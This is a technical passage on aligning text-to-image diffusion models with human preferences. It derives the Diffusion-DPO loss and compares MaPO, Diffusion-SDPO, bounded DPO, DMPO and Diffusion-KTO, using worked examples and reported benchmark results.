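The derivation starts from the objective described earlier, the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model. For each prompt, the distribution that maximises this objective has a simple form:

$$p^*(x\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(c,x)/\beta}$$

The best model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, and $Z(c)$ rescales the results to sum to one. If one image has a reward one point higher than another, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of about 2.7 when $\beta=1$, and by about 22,000 when $\beta=0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore concentrates probability on a few high-reward images and reduces variety, while a large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the reference.

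Nobody can compute $Z(c)$, because it sums over every possible image. DPO avoids the problem by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(c,x)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

The same formula applies to any fine-tuned model $p_\theta$. It gives the model's implicit reward, which is the reward for which the model would already be optimal. An image has a high implicit reward if fine-tuning made it more likely than it was under the reference model.

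The next step puts the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry model, where only the difference between two rewards matters. Both images share a prompt, so $\beta\log Z(c)$ cancels:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(x^w)-g(x^l)\,]\big),\qquad g(x)=\log p_\theta(x\mid c)-\log p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the amount by which fine-tuning has raised the log-probability of image $x$.

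The algebra so far is exact if people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes and the network can represent the best distribution. Language models can use this loss directly, but diffusion models can't because it requires the probability of a finished image.

### From sampling paths to one noise level

Diffusion-DPO avoids this problem by working with whole sampling paths, from pure noise to finished image. A path's probability is the product of its step probabilities, which the network supplies. The penalty for diverging from the reference model then has to apply to paths as well. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) points out that this path penalty is an upper bound on the original one, because two models can produce the same images by different paths and the path penalty also counts that difference.

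However, a preference dataset contains only finished images, not paths. Strictly, training should average over all the paths by which the current model could have reached each image. The distribution of these paths has no closed form, takes a lot of compute to sample, and changes whenever the weights change. Diffusion-DPO instead uses the ordinary noising process, which adds noise to the finished image. This substitution is reasonable if the model's own intermediate states look like noised images, which its original training aimed for.

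Using full paths would also require a lot of computation. The log-probability ratio for a path is a sum over up to a thousand steps, and training would need that sum for two images and two networks. One can write the sum as $T$ times the average of its terms over randomly chosen steps and then move the averaging outside the function $-\log\sigma$. Because this function is convex, the result is an upper bound on the intended loss by Jensen's inequality. Each update can then use a single random noise level.

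The bound can be loose. Suppose the value inside $\sigma$ is 2 at half the noise levels and −2 at the other half. Averaging the values first gives 0, for a loss of 0.69, while computing the loss at each level and then averaging gives 1.13. Training on the bound therefore pushes the model to satisfy the preference at every noise level separately, although the original objective requires only the average to satisfy it.

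What remains is the probability of one denoising step. Each step follows a Gaussian distribution whose centre depends on the predicted noise and whose width is the same for both networks. The logarithm of the ratio between two such Gaussians is a difference of squared distances, which becomes a weighted difference of denoising errors. Writing $\Delta^w$ and $\Delta^l$ for the relative errors on the preferred and dispreferred images, the loss is

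$$L=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(-\beta T\,\omega(\lambda_t)\,(\Delta^w-\Delta^l)\big)$$

Here $\omega(\lambda_t)$ is a weight that depends on the noise level. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the loss in this form, as a difference between two differences. Implementations usually set the weight to a constant, which is one more approximation. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, absorb the constants into $\beta$ and write

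$$L=-\log\sigma\left(-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,(\Delta^w-\Delta^l)\right)$$

This is why published values of $\beta$ run into the thousands.

Yang and colleagues derive the same loss more briefly, without using the paths. At a given noise level, each network's prediction implies an estimate of the clean image. They treat the true image as Gaussian around that estimate, put the resulting probability directly into the DPO loss, and set a factor that varies with the noise level to 1 as an approximation. Their derivation makes it easier to see that, in practice, the loss compares how well two networks can recover each image from one noisy copy.

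In each training step, the program draws a pair from the dataset, picks a noise level and adds noise to both images. Fu and colleagues add the same noise to each image, while other versions of the formula allow separate noise. The model and its frozen reference each predict the noise in both images, which takes four network evaluations. The step updates only the model's weights.

### How a pair changes the model

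The preference margin is $m=\Delta^l-\Delta^w$, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m/2)$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L=\frac{\beta}{2}\;\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta m}{2}\right)\Big(\nabla_\theta\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x^w_t,t,c)\|^2-\nabla_\theta\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x^l_t,t,c)\|^2\Big)$$

Training moves the weights against this gradient, so the first term in the large brackets lowers the error on the preferred image, just as ordinary fine-tuning on that image would. The second term, which is the negative example's whole contribution, has the opposite sign and raises the error on the dispreferred image.

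The factor in front sets the size of the push. With $\beta=2000$ it takes these values:

| Preference margin | Factor $\sigma(-\beta m/2)$ |
|---|---|
| −0.003 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.0005 | 0.38 |
| 0.001 | 0.27 |
| 0.003 | 0.05 |

At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair gets a factor of 0.5. Pairs that the model ranks the wrong way relative to the reference get a factor above 0.5, and pairs with a large positive margin get a factor near zero. As Fu and colleagues note, the factor multiplies both gradients equally, so it doesn't change the direction of the update.

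The reference model appears only in that factor. Its errors don't depend on the weights being trained, so they drop out of the brackets. No term in the gradient pulls the model back toward the reference, although people often describe it as an anchor. Training is restrained because the push weakens as the margin grows. A larger $\beta$ weakens it sooner. At a margin of 0.001, raising $\beta$ from 2,000 to 5,000 lowers the factor from 0.27 to 0.08. But $\beta$ also multiplies the whole gradient, and *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes it as the overall strength of the contrast between the two images. That description fits early training, when the margin is near zero and a larger $\beta$ strengthens the push. Once the margin has grown enough, a larger $\beta$ weakens the push overall.

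For example, suppose $\beta=2000$ and, after some training, the relative error is −0.0002 on the preferred image and +0.0003 on the dispreferred one. The margin is 0.0005, so the value inside $\sigma$ is $1000\times0.0005=0.5$. Since $\sigma(0.5)=0.62$, the model assigns the recorded choice a probability of 62%, and the loss is 0.474. The table adds two other outcomes with the same margin.

| Relative error, preferred | Relative error, dispreferred | Loss | Presumed effect of training |
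|---|---|---|---|
| −0.0002 | +0.0003 | 0.474 | preferred image more likely, dispreferred less |
| +0.0003 | +0.0008 | 0.474 | both less likely |
| −0.0008 | −0.0003 | 0.474 | both more likely |

In the middle row, the model has become worse at denoising the image people chose, but the loss is the same as in the first row. Fu and colleagues observed both errors rising in practice, during ordinary Diffusion-DPO training.

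### The original training and later human tests

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on Pick-a-Pic, using 2,048 pairs per update. *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference* (Hong, Paul and colleagues, 2024) copied this batch size. Yang and colleagues report that the released SDXL model was trained for 1,000 updates, so training used about two million pairs, or each pair in version 2 of the dataset a little over twice on average. They also say that full training on SDXL takes thousands of GPU hours.

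The original study also compared training on pairs with plain fine-tuning on the preferred images. Hong and colleagues cite it as finding that plain fine-tuning can make a strong model such as SDXL worse. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) and, later, Lu and colleagues reported the same harm to SDXL.

Esser and colleagues soon took the method beyond research models, applying it to versions of Stable Diffusion 3 with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. They trained small added matrices instead of all the weights, for 4,000 updates on the smaller model and 2,000 on the larger. They showed people images for 128 prompts, collected roughly three votes per prompt for each comparison, and concluded that the method could tune both models to human preference. The tuned models generally made more attractive pictures with better spelling. The test was fairly small, with under 400 votes per comparison, but it used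 human judges and a newer model.

Diffusion-DPO did less well in a larger public vote. On Imgsys, a site where anonymous users choose between images from different models, SDXL tuned with Diffusion-DPO ranked 20th of 25 on 3 June 2024, while unmodified SDXL ranked 18th. Hong and colleagues report these ranks in arguing for their own method. The ranks are close enough that their order may mean little, but there is no sign of a large improvement. Visitors also chose images under different conditions from raters in a controlled study.

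### MaPO and the case against a reference model

The method that Hong and colleagues proposed is margin-aware preference optimization, or MaPO, which drops the reference model. Their argument starts from what a low Diffusion-DPO loss guarantees. If the model satisfies a pair, then

$$\log p_\theta(x^w)-\log p_\theta(x^l)>\log p_{\text{ref}}(x^w)-\log p_{\text{ref}}(x^l)$$

A pair counts as a success when the preferred image's log-probability minus the dispreferred image's is higher than it was under the reference model, even if the result is still negative. Suppose a developer wants cartoons, and the reference model gives a cartoon a log-probability 40 lower than a photograph of the same scene. If training narrows the difference to 30, the pair counts as a success, although the photograph is still far more likely. Hong and colleagues use the term "reference mismatch" for cases where the preferred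 images differ so much from what the reference model makes that a relative improvement still leaves them rare.

They describe a second kind of mismatch, in which the reference model already finds the dispreferred image much less likely, as it may with explicit images. They argue that the model then has little left to learn from the pair through Diffusion-DPO. This argument is less convincing, because every margin is zero at the start of training, whatever the reference model's preferences, so such a pair has the same initial weight as any other.

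Hong, Paul and colleagues (2026) published a revised version under the same title, with a broader argument and a different loss. They say that DPO assumes the images in a pair come from the best possible model, and that real datasets break this assumption. But the derivation above does not depend on where the images come from. Lai and colleagues also state that the pairs need not come from the reference model, though pairs from a similar model make the learned reward more reliable. A mismatch can therefore make it harder to learn from a limited dataset, but it does not make the loss invalid.

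In the 2026 version, with $e^w$ and $e^l$ for the model's own denoising errors on the two images, the loss is

$$L_{\text{MaPO}}=e^w-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(\phi(e^w)-\phi(e^l)\big),\qquad \phi(z)=\left(\frac{z}{e^z-1}\right)^{\beta}$$

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred image. The second compares the two images through $\phi$, which is close to 1 when the error is near zero and falls toward 0 as the error grows. $\beta$ controls how quickly $\phi$ falls and no longer sets a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

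Because $\phi$ stays between 0 and 1, the difference between the two scores cannot exceed 1. The implicit reward in Diffusion-DPO has no such limit, so training can keep widening the margin. $\phi$ also flattens as the error rises, so once the model denoises the dispreferred image badly, denoising it even worse barely changes the loss. The ordinary fine-tuning term still acts on the preferred image.

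However, without a reference model, MaPO compares raw errors and doesn't correct for some images being harder to denoise than others. If a user prefers a crowded market scene to an empty sky, the comparison term may treat the pair as wrongly ranked simply because the market scene starts with the higher error.

### What MaPO achieved

For the 2024 version, Hong and colleagues built small datasets with extreme mismatches. They took 1,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic and had SDXL generate both images in each pair. In one set, the preferred images were cartoons or pixel art and the dispreferred ones were realistic. In the other, each dispreferred image came from a prompt that asked for sexual content. GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, then judged the results.

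On 100 new prompts, GPT-4o chose MaPO over both Diffusion-DPO and plain fine-tuning in more than 73% of cartoon comparisons and in almost every pixel-art comparison. On prompts that tend to produce unsafe images, it chose MaPO over Diffusion-DPO 87% of the time and over plain fine-tuning 92% of the time. Because these percentages only reflect which image GPT-4o judged better and safer, they don't show how many of MaPO's images were safe.

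The 2026 experiments used more data and better images. Hong and colleagues drew 20,000 prompts, generated images with the newer FLUX.1-schnell model, and filtered them with automatic judges. As they enlarged the training set for safe generation, MaPO kept improving, while fine-tuning on the preferred images alone got gradually worse. This is direct evidence that the dispreferred images helped in this task. MaPO's lead over Diffusion-DPO was smallest for depicting East Asian people, larger for safety, and largest for the cartoon style. The measured mismatch between SDXL's images and the training images increased in the same order.

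For general quality, they trained SDXL on Pick-a-Pic and scored images for its test prompts:

| SDXL with | Aesthetic score | HPSv2.1 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| no fine-tuning | 6.03 | 30.0 | 22.4 |
| preferred images only | 5.95 | 29.6 | 22.0 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 6.03 | 31.1 | 22.9 |
| SmPO-Diffusion | 6.18 | 30.8 | 23.0 |
| MaPO | 6.34 | 31.2 | 22.9 |

MaPO and Diffusion-DPO score almost the same on the two metrics that use the prompt, and MaPO scores higher on aesthetics. Both beat training on preferred images alone, which lowered all three scores. The 2024 version of MaPO scored 6.17 on aesthetics and 22.5 on PickScore, so its standing depends partly on the later changes. That earlier version ranked 7th on Imgsys.

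These results don't isolate the effect of the reference model, because MaPO also adds ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred image. This fine-tuning may explain much of MaPO's advantage on styles, since fine-tuning alone did better than Diffusion-DPO in the 2024 cartoon experiment. Hong and colleagues also tried weakening the restraint in Diffusion-DPO by lowering $\beta$ from 2,500 to 1,000, 500 and 50, but still got only faint cartoon features.

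MaPO's personalization test also weakens the case against reference models. The task was to make SDXL draw a particular dog from a few photographs, and it had the largest mismatch of all. MaPO scored 89.51 for similarity to the target, only slightly above the 89.12 scored by direct consistency optimization, a specialised method that does use a reference model.

The saving in computing resources is easier to establish. Training on four GPUs without a second network took 14.5% less time and used 17.5% less peak memory than Diffusion-DPO at the same batch size, and each GPU could handle batches four times as large.

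### What a relative loss leaves out

Adding the same amount to both relative errors in a pair leaves the Diffusion-DPO loss unchanged, as the worked example showed, so the loss cannot represent the judgement that both images are unacceptable. Suppose a user asks for a portrait of a pianist and gets two pictures with mangled hands, one with seven fingers and one with nine. If the user picks the one with seven, training lowers the error on that picture and raises it on the other. The user would have wanted a higher error on both, but preference pairs have no label for that.

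DPO is practical because $\beta\log Z(c)$ cancels, but the absolute level of the reward cancels with it. Training therefore pushes against the less favoured image even when both images in a pair are good.

MaPO restores an absolute term, but only for the preferred image, and this term always trains the model toward that image. In the pianist example, it would train the model directly on the seven-fingered hand. If both images in a pair were unsafe, using MaPO on them would be worse than ignoring the pair.

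Developers can avoid the problem when they build the dataset, by discarding pairs in which both images fail or by matching each bad image with an acceptable one, as Hong and colleagues did for safety. Both options require someone to first label each image as acceptable or not. Diffusion-KTO trains directly on such labels, so two bad images for the same prompt can both count as negative examples.

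## How pushing away one image can damage the wanted ones

Diffusion-DPO raises the denoising error on the dispreferred image, and this can also raise the error on the preferred one. The loss may keep falling while the pictures get worse. Researchers first studied this problem in language models, where the probability of the preferred answer often drops during DPO training, and much of the theory comes from that work.

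### Why the two errors move together

Both errors can rise together without raising the Diffusion-DPO loss, as the equal-loss example showed. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) call this under-specification in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, because the loss sets a target for the margin but not for either output alone.

One network denoises both images, with one set of weights. A change that worsens its prediction for one picture will usually alter its prediction for the other as well. How much depends on the gradients. Let $e^w$ and $e^l$ be the model's denoising errors on the preferred and dispreferred images, and let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be their gradients with respect to the weights. With the factor common to both gradients absorbed into the step size $\eta$, one update moves the weights by $-\eta(g_w-g_l)$. For a small step, the errors change by approximately

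$$\delta e^w\approx-\eta\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \delta e^l\approx\eta\big(\|g_l\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

In the first expression, $\|g_w\|^2$ is the improvement from training on the preferred image, and the dot product $g_w\cdot g_l$ is how much training against the dispreferred image reduces that improvement. If the dot product is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$, the error on the preferred image goes up. Yuan and colleagues derived the same conditions for log-probabilities, and the versions below are for denoising errors.

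| Size of $g_w\cdot g_l$ | Preferred error | Dispreferred error |
|---|---|---|
| below both $\|g_w\|^2$ and $\|g_l\|^2$ | falls | rises |
| above $\|g_w\|^2$ only | rises | rises more |
| above $\|g_l\|^2$ only | falls less | falls |

In the last row, both errors fall and the preferred error falls more, but it falls less than it would without the dispreferred image. The margin grows in every row because its change is $\eta\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which can't be negative. A developer therefore can't tell these cases apart from the loss alone.

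The remaining question is how often the gradients overlap enough to do harm. Both images share a prompt and a noise level, and often the same noise. At high noise levels the two inputs are nearly identical, so their gradients should be similar. In language models, Yuan and colleagues show that the overlap grows as two answers share more words, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) identifies similarity between the answers in a pair as an important cause of falling likelihoods.

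For both errors to rise, the dispreferred image must also have the longer gradient. Yuan and colleagues often observed this in language models. There is reason to expect it in diffusion models too, because the gradient of a squared error scales with the error in the predicted noise, so the dispreferred image's gradient tends to grow as training raises its error. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m/2)$ works against this growth by shrinking as the margin widens, but the squared error has no upper limit.

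Unstable optimisation could also make the preferred output less likely. To rule this out, *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) trained language models for 100 steps on a single prompt and reported only runs in which the loss decreased at every step. The probability of the preferred answer still fell. *DPO-Shift* also found large drops in the probability of both preferred and rejected answers on test data.

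Such a drop isn't always harmful. If both images are worse than what the model normally makes, making both less likely could be right, provided the probability moves to better images. But the loss doesn't control where the probability goes. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that a language model's probabilities sum to one, so any probability the two answers lose must go to answers outside the pair, which nobody has rated.

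### Rising errors and saturated images

Fu and colleagues tracked the errors while fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic for 2,000 updates of 2,048 pairs each. The margin widened as intended, but the relative errors on both images tended to rise. The pictures they generated every 500 updates became oversaturated and developed texture artefacts. When they trained for longer, HPSv2 and PickScore rose at first, then levelled off or declined.

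This matches the gradient argument's prediction, but two things can happen together without one causing the other. Better evidence comes from changing the dispreferred image's influence and seeing whether the damage disappears.

### A limit on the dispreferred gradient

Diffusion-SDPO, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, multiplies the dispreferred gradient by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The update becomes $-\eta(g_w-\lambda g_l)$, and the preferred error changes by about

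$$\delta e^w\approx-\eta\big(\|g_w\|^2-\lambda\,g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

If the dot product is zero or negative, the dispreferred image does no harm to the preferred one, and $\lambda$ can stay at 1. If it is positive, the preferred error doesn't rise as long as

$$\lambda\le\frac{\|g_w\|^2}{g_w\cdot g_l}$$

The method then adds a safety margin $\mu$ between 0 and 1:

$$\lambda_{\text{safe}}=\frac{(1-\mu)\,\|g_w\|^2}{g_w\cdot g_l},\quad\text{clipped to }[0,1]$$

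Suppose a network has two weights, and its gradients are $g_w=(2,0)$ and $g_l=(4,3)$. Then $\|g_w\|^2=4$ and $g_w\cdot g_l=8$, so the limit is 0.5, and $\mu=0.6$ lowers it to 0.2. The table shows the first-order effect of one step, in units of $\eta$.

| $\lambda$ | Change in preferred error | Change in dispreferred error | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Diffusion-DPO) | +4 | +17 | +13 |
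| 0.5 (the limit) | 0 | +4.5 | +4.5 |
| 0.2 (with $\mu=0.6$) | −2.4 | −3.0 | −0.6 |
| 0 (preferred image only) | −4 | −8 | −4 |

The bottom row shows why a dispreferred image might be useful. Training only on the preferred image also makes the dispreferred one easier to denoise, and in this example its error falls twice as much as the preferred image's. In the row for 0.2, the preferred error falls but the margin shrinks slightly, so the safeguard protects the preferred image without guaranteeing a wider margin. In their training runs, Fu and colleagues found that both errors fell and the margin still widened.

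Computing the dot product over all the weights of a real network raised the time per training step from 183 to 314 seconds. Fu and colleagues therefore use gradients with respect to the predicted noise, which are the errors in that prediction. Comparing the two error maps adds about one second per step. This is an approximation, because similar errors in the output don't always require similar changes to the weights, and $\mu$ has to compensate for the difference. They set $\mu$ to 0.9 for Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and to 0.6 on SDXL.

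On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the safeguard raised Diffusion-DPO's ImageReward score from 0.17 to 0.62 and its HPSv2 score from 27.43 to 28.27. Weakening the dispreferred term with a constant $\lambda$ throughout training was enough to raise HPSv2 to 28.03, about 70% of the full gain. On SDXL the improvement was small, from 1.02 to 1.03 on ImageReward.

The effect was much larger on FLUX.1-dev, a rectified-flow model with 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues trained it on 186,000 pairs of their own. GenEval, in the last column, tests whether the picture contains what the prompt describes.

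| FLUX.1-dev | Learning rate | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| untuned | – | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Diffusion-DPO | $10^{-5}$ | −0.78 | 0.23 |
| Diffusion-DPO | $10^{-7}$ | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Diffusion-DPO with safeguard | $10^{-5}$ | 1.11 | 0.71 |

At the higher learning rate, plain Diffusion-DPO ruined the model, while the same training with the safeguard improved it. At the lower rate, plain Diffusion-DPO barely changed the model. The two rates differ by a factor of 100 and there are no results for rates between them, so a moderate rate might have worked without the safeguard.

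Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is first-order. It weakens where the loss curves sharply, because a real step can then raise the error on the preferred image even though the formula predicts a fall. They also acknowledge that the output-space estimate can be noisy or biased. The derivation considers only one pair, while each update on Stable Diffusion 1.5 combined 2,048, so one pair's dispreferred image can still raise the error on another pair's preferred image.

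### Bounded DPO

Cho and colleagues change the loss itself. In ordinary DPO for language models, training can make the loss as small as it likes by driving the rejected answer's probability toward zero, whatever happens to the preferred answer. Bounded DPO replaces the rejected answer's probability with a mixture of the trained and reference models:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(x^l)=\kappa\,p_\theta(x^l)+(1-\kappa)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x^l)$$

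The mixture can't fall below $(1-\kappa)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x^l)$, so the rejected answer's contribution to the value inside $\sigma$, before multiplication by $\beta$, can't exceed $-\ln(1-\kappa)$. With a mixing weight of $\kappa=0.9$, this limit is $-\ln 0.1=2.30$.

| Rejected output's probability, relative to the reference | Contribution in DPO | Contribution in bounded DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
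| 1/10 | 2.30 | 1.66 |
| 1/1,000 | 6.91 | 2.29 |

Once the contribution is near its ceiling, training can reduce the loss substantially only by making the preferred answer more likely. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a dataset with a single pair, the best solution gives the preferred answer a probability of 1. They also prove that if training starts at the reference model and the loss falls at every step, the preferred answer keeps at least $1-\kappa$ of its original probability. This guarantee is weak at $\kappa=0.9$, where the probability could still fall from 40% to 4%.

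Tee and colleagues adapted the method to diffusion models. Let $D^w$ and $D^l$ be the relative errors on the two images, multiplied by the number of steps $T$ and the noise-level weight. Their loss simplifies to

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,[D^w-M(D^l)]\big),\qquad M(D)=-\ln\big(\kappa e^{-D}+1-\kappa\big)$$

The function $M$ levels off at 2.30 when $\kappa=0.9$, so raising an already large dispreferred error brings almost no further benefit. This ceiling matters only if $D^l$ becomes large, because for small errors $M(D)$ is roughly $\kappa D$ and the method does little more than give the dispreferred term 90% of its usual weight. The derivation also requires one more inequality than Diffusion-DPO's, because the logarithm of a mixture doesn't split into separate denoising steps.

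The measured benefit over Diffusion-DPO is uneven. Tee and colleagues tested both methods with four random seeds. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic prompts, ImageReward was 0.32 ± 0.11 with the bound and 0.30 ± 0.07 without it, which is not a clear difference. On prompts from HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2, the bound clearly raised ImageReward, from 0.16 ± 0.08 to 0.36 ± 0.02. On SDXL, the bound lowered PickScore on both sets of prompts. The bound mattered more in Diff-SNPO, where images blurred without it.

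*PrefPI* (2026), which uses Diffusion-DPO as a baseline, also caps the dispreferred term and penalises any rise beyond the cap. Training became much more stable, but the same experiments added gradient clipping and weight averaging, so they don't isolate the cap's effect.

### DPOP, DSPO and DMPO

DPO-Positive, or DPOP, adds a penalty whenever the preferred output becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors*, use it for video, because they found that aggressive updates can damage frames that were already correct. With relative errors $\Delta^w$ and $\Delta^l$, the value inside $\sigma$ becomes

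$$-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\big[\Delta^w-\Delta^l+\gamma\max(0,\Delta^w)\big]$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. While the preferred error is above the reference, its gradient has $1+\gamma$ times the usual weight. Below the reference, the loss is the same as ordinary Diffusion-DPO. Cho and colleagues object that training can still satisfy DPOP by suppressing the rejected output without improving the preferred one.

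A simpler remedy is to add ordinary training on the preferred output to the DPO loss. Cho and colleagues warn that this method can gradually become training on preferred outputs alone, because the DPO part's influence shrinks as the margin grows while the added term keeps a constant weight. At common language-model settings, the added term outweighs DPO's push toward the preferred answer by at least ten to one from the start.

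Direct score preference optimization (DSPO) derives its loss from score matching and puts increasing weight on the preferred image during training. This may explain why adding the safeguard raised DSPO's ImageReward score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 only from 0.65 to 0.66.

*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* proposes DMPO, which swaps the model and the target distribution in the divergence that training minimises. The paper argues that Diffusion-DPO spreads probability over everything people might like, which dilutes the result, while DMPO concentrates on what they like most. With $u$ for the value inside $\sigma$ in Diffusion-DPO, the DMPO loss is lowest at

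$$u^*=\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is a setting chosen by the developer. If $\alpha=0.1$, the best value is 2.20, and widening the margin beyond that point increases the loss. But a target for the margin still leaves each error free. Fu and colleagues found that the preferred error drifted upward under DMPO too, and the safeguard raised its ImageReward score from 0.32 to 0.71.

### Whether the dispreferred images help at all

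A developer might leave out the dispreferred image to avoid this damage, and Fu and colleagues include that option in their comparisons. The ImageReward scores below are for HPSv2 test prompts.

| Training on Pick-a-Pic | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| none | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| preferred images only | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.17 | 1.02 |
| Diffusion-DPO with safeguard | 0.62 | 1.03 |
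| DPOP | 0.37 | – |
| DSPO | 0.65 | 1.01 |
| DSPO with safeguard | 0.66 | 1.07 |
| DMPO | 0.32 | 1.02 |
| DMPO with safeguard | 0.71 | 1.05 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, training on the preferred images alone worked far better than plain Diffusion-DPO, and the safeguard mostly made up for the damage done by the dispreferred images. Only DMPO with the safeguard clearly beat training on preferred images alone, by 0.04 to 0.06 across three sets of prompts. On SDXL, training on preferred images alone made the model worse, while every method that used pairs improved it on this score. Diffusion-DPO's gain on SDXL depends on the scorer, since its PickScore on the same prompts was 22.88, compared with 22.90 for untuned SDXL.

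Lu and colleagues found the same reversal with their own scores, and other papers report it too. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, *SUDO* (2025) reports ImageReward scores, apparently multiplied by 100, of −14.81 before training, 45.03 after training on preferred images alone and 4.13 after Diffusion-DPO. *SUDO* and *InPO* (2025) both found that training on preferred images alone substantially harmed SDXL. These may not be independent confirmations. Fu and colleagues scored publicly released models wherever they could, and if the other papers did too, some of their scores are for the same models.

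The usual explanation is again that Pick-a-Pic's preferred images are no better than SDXL's own. *InPO* states this as fact, while *SUDO* calls it likely. The explanation fits the results, but neither paper tests it by training SDXL on better preferred images with everything else unchanged. Hong and colleagues came closer in a safety experiment, where fine-tuning only on preferred images from a newer model still gave worse results with more data. However, that experiment is only weak evidence about general quality. For language models, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that the quality of the preferred answers mattered most to the result, and that of the rejected answers much less.

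There is better evidence that damage from the dispreferred gradient explains Diffusion-DPO's poor result on Stable Diffusion 1.5. When Fu and colleagues changed that gradient's weight and trained on the same data, most of the gap between Diffusion-DPO and training on preferred images disappeared. Such damage doesn't explain why training on pairs helps SDXL.

Pairs may help SDXL because even a comparison of two weak images is informative. The choice of $\mu$ offers modest evidence for this. Setting $\mu=1$ would remove the dispreferred gradient entirely, but the safeguarded methods did best on SDXL with $\mu$ around 0.6, though a wide range of values worked almost as well. Another possibility is that Diffusion-DPO changes SDXL less, because its gradient shrinks as the margin grows, while ordinary fine-tuning keeps training the model toward the weaker images. Testing this would require comparing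 models that had moved equally far from the original, and none of these papers reports such a comparison.

It may also matter which parts of the dispreferred image the model learns to avoid. *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to regions where the reference model's errors on the two images differ and which correspond to words in the prompt, so parts of the background that the prompt doesn't mention count for less. In a blind test on SDXL, raters preferred its results to Diffusion-DPO's in 63.3% to 70.7% of comparisons. Tests that flattened or shuffled the weights indicated that their placement mattered, so some of plain Diffusion-DPO's weakness may come from pushing away the whole image when people objected to only part of it.

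## Learning from images labelled one at a time, and from bad images alone

With binary labels, an annotator can reject both pictures of the pianist. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024) introduced Diffusion-KTO to train on such labels. It adapts Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues developed for language models.

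### Gains and losses

KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, such as their current wealth, rather than by the total they end up with. The same change also feels smaller the farther it is from that point. Going from winning nothing to winning 100 dollars feels like a larger step than going from 1,000 to 1,100, and losses work the same way. The function $\sigma$ has roughly this shape, steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so KTO uses it as the utility function, which converts a gain or loss into a value.

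In Diffusion-KTO, the gain is an image's implicit reward, or how much more likely fine-tuning has made it. For one noisy copy this is $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the relative error and $\beta$ absorbs the constants as before. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{desirable}}=-\sigma\left(-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\Delta-Q_{\text{ref}}\right),\qquad L_{\text{undesirable}}=-\sigma\left(\tfrac{\beta}{2}\Delta+Q_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

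The first loss falls as the model gets better at denoising a desirable image, and the second falls as it gets worse at denoising an undesirable one. The reference point $Q_{\text{ref}}$ stands for the divergence between the model and its frozen copy. Li and colleagues estimate it as the average implicit reward over a batch of $m$ unrelated denoising steps, or zero if that average is negative:

$$Q_{\text{ref}}=\max\left(0,\;-\frac{\beta}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_i\right)$$

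Suppose $\beta=5000$ and the average relative error in the batch is −0.0004. Then the reference point $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is 1. A desirable image with the same relative error has an implicit reward of 1 and counts as no gain, while one at −0.0012 has a reward of 3 and counts as a gain of 2. If errors have risen on average, the reference point stays at zero. A desirable image that has become harder to denoise then counts as a loss, even if the errors on other images have risen more.

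Li and colleagues compared the sigmoid $\sigma(x)$ with two other utility functions. Diffusion-DPO uses the first, $\log\sigma(x)$, whose slope approaches zero only for large gains. The slope of the second, $-\log\sigma(-x)$, approaches zero only for large losses. In a toy problem with two-dimensional points, $\log\sigma(x)$ pushed the model so far from the undesirable points that it missed the desirable ones. With $-\log\sigma(-x)$, the model behaved much as if it had been trained on desirable points alone, and it still produced some undesirable ones. The sigmoid fell between these two in the toy problem and gave the best PickScore on real images.

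Its slope shrinks in both directions, which Li and colleagues argue makes it robust to noisy labels. A label that contradicts what the model has learned from many others has little effect, but so does a correct label on an image that the model gets badly wrong.

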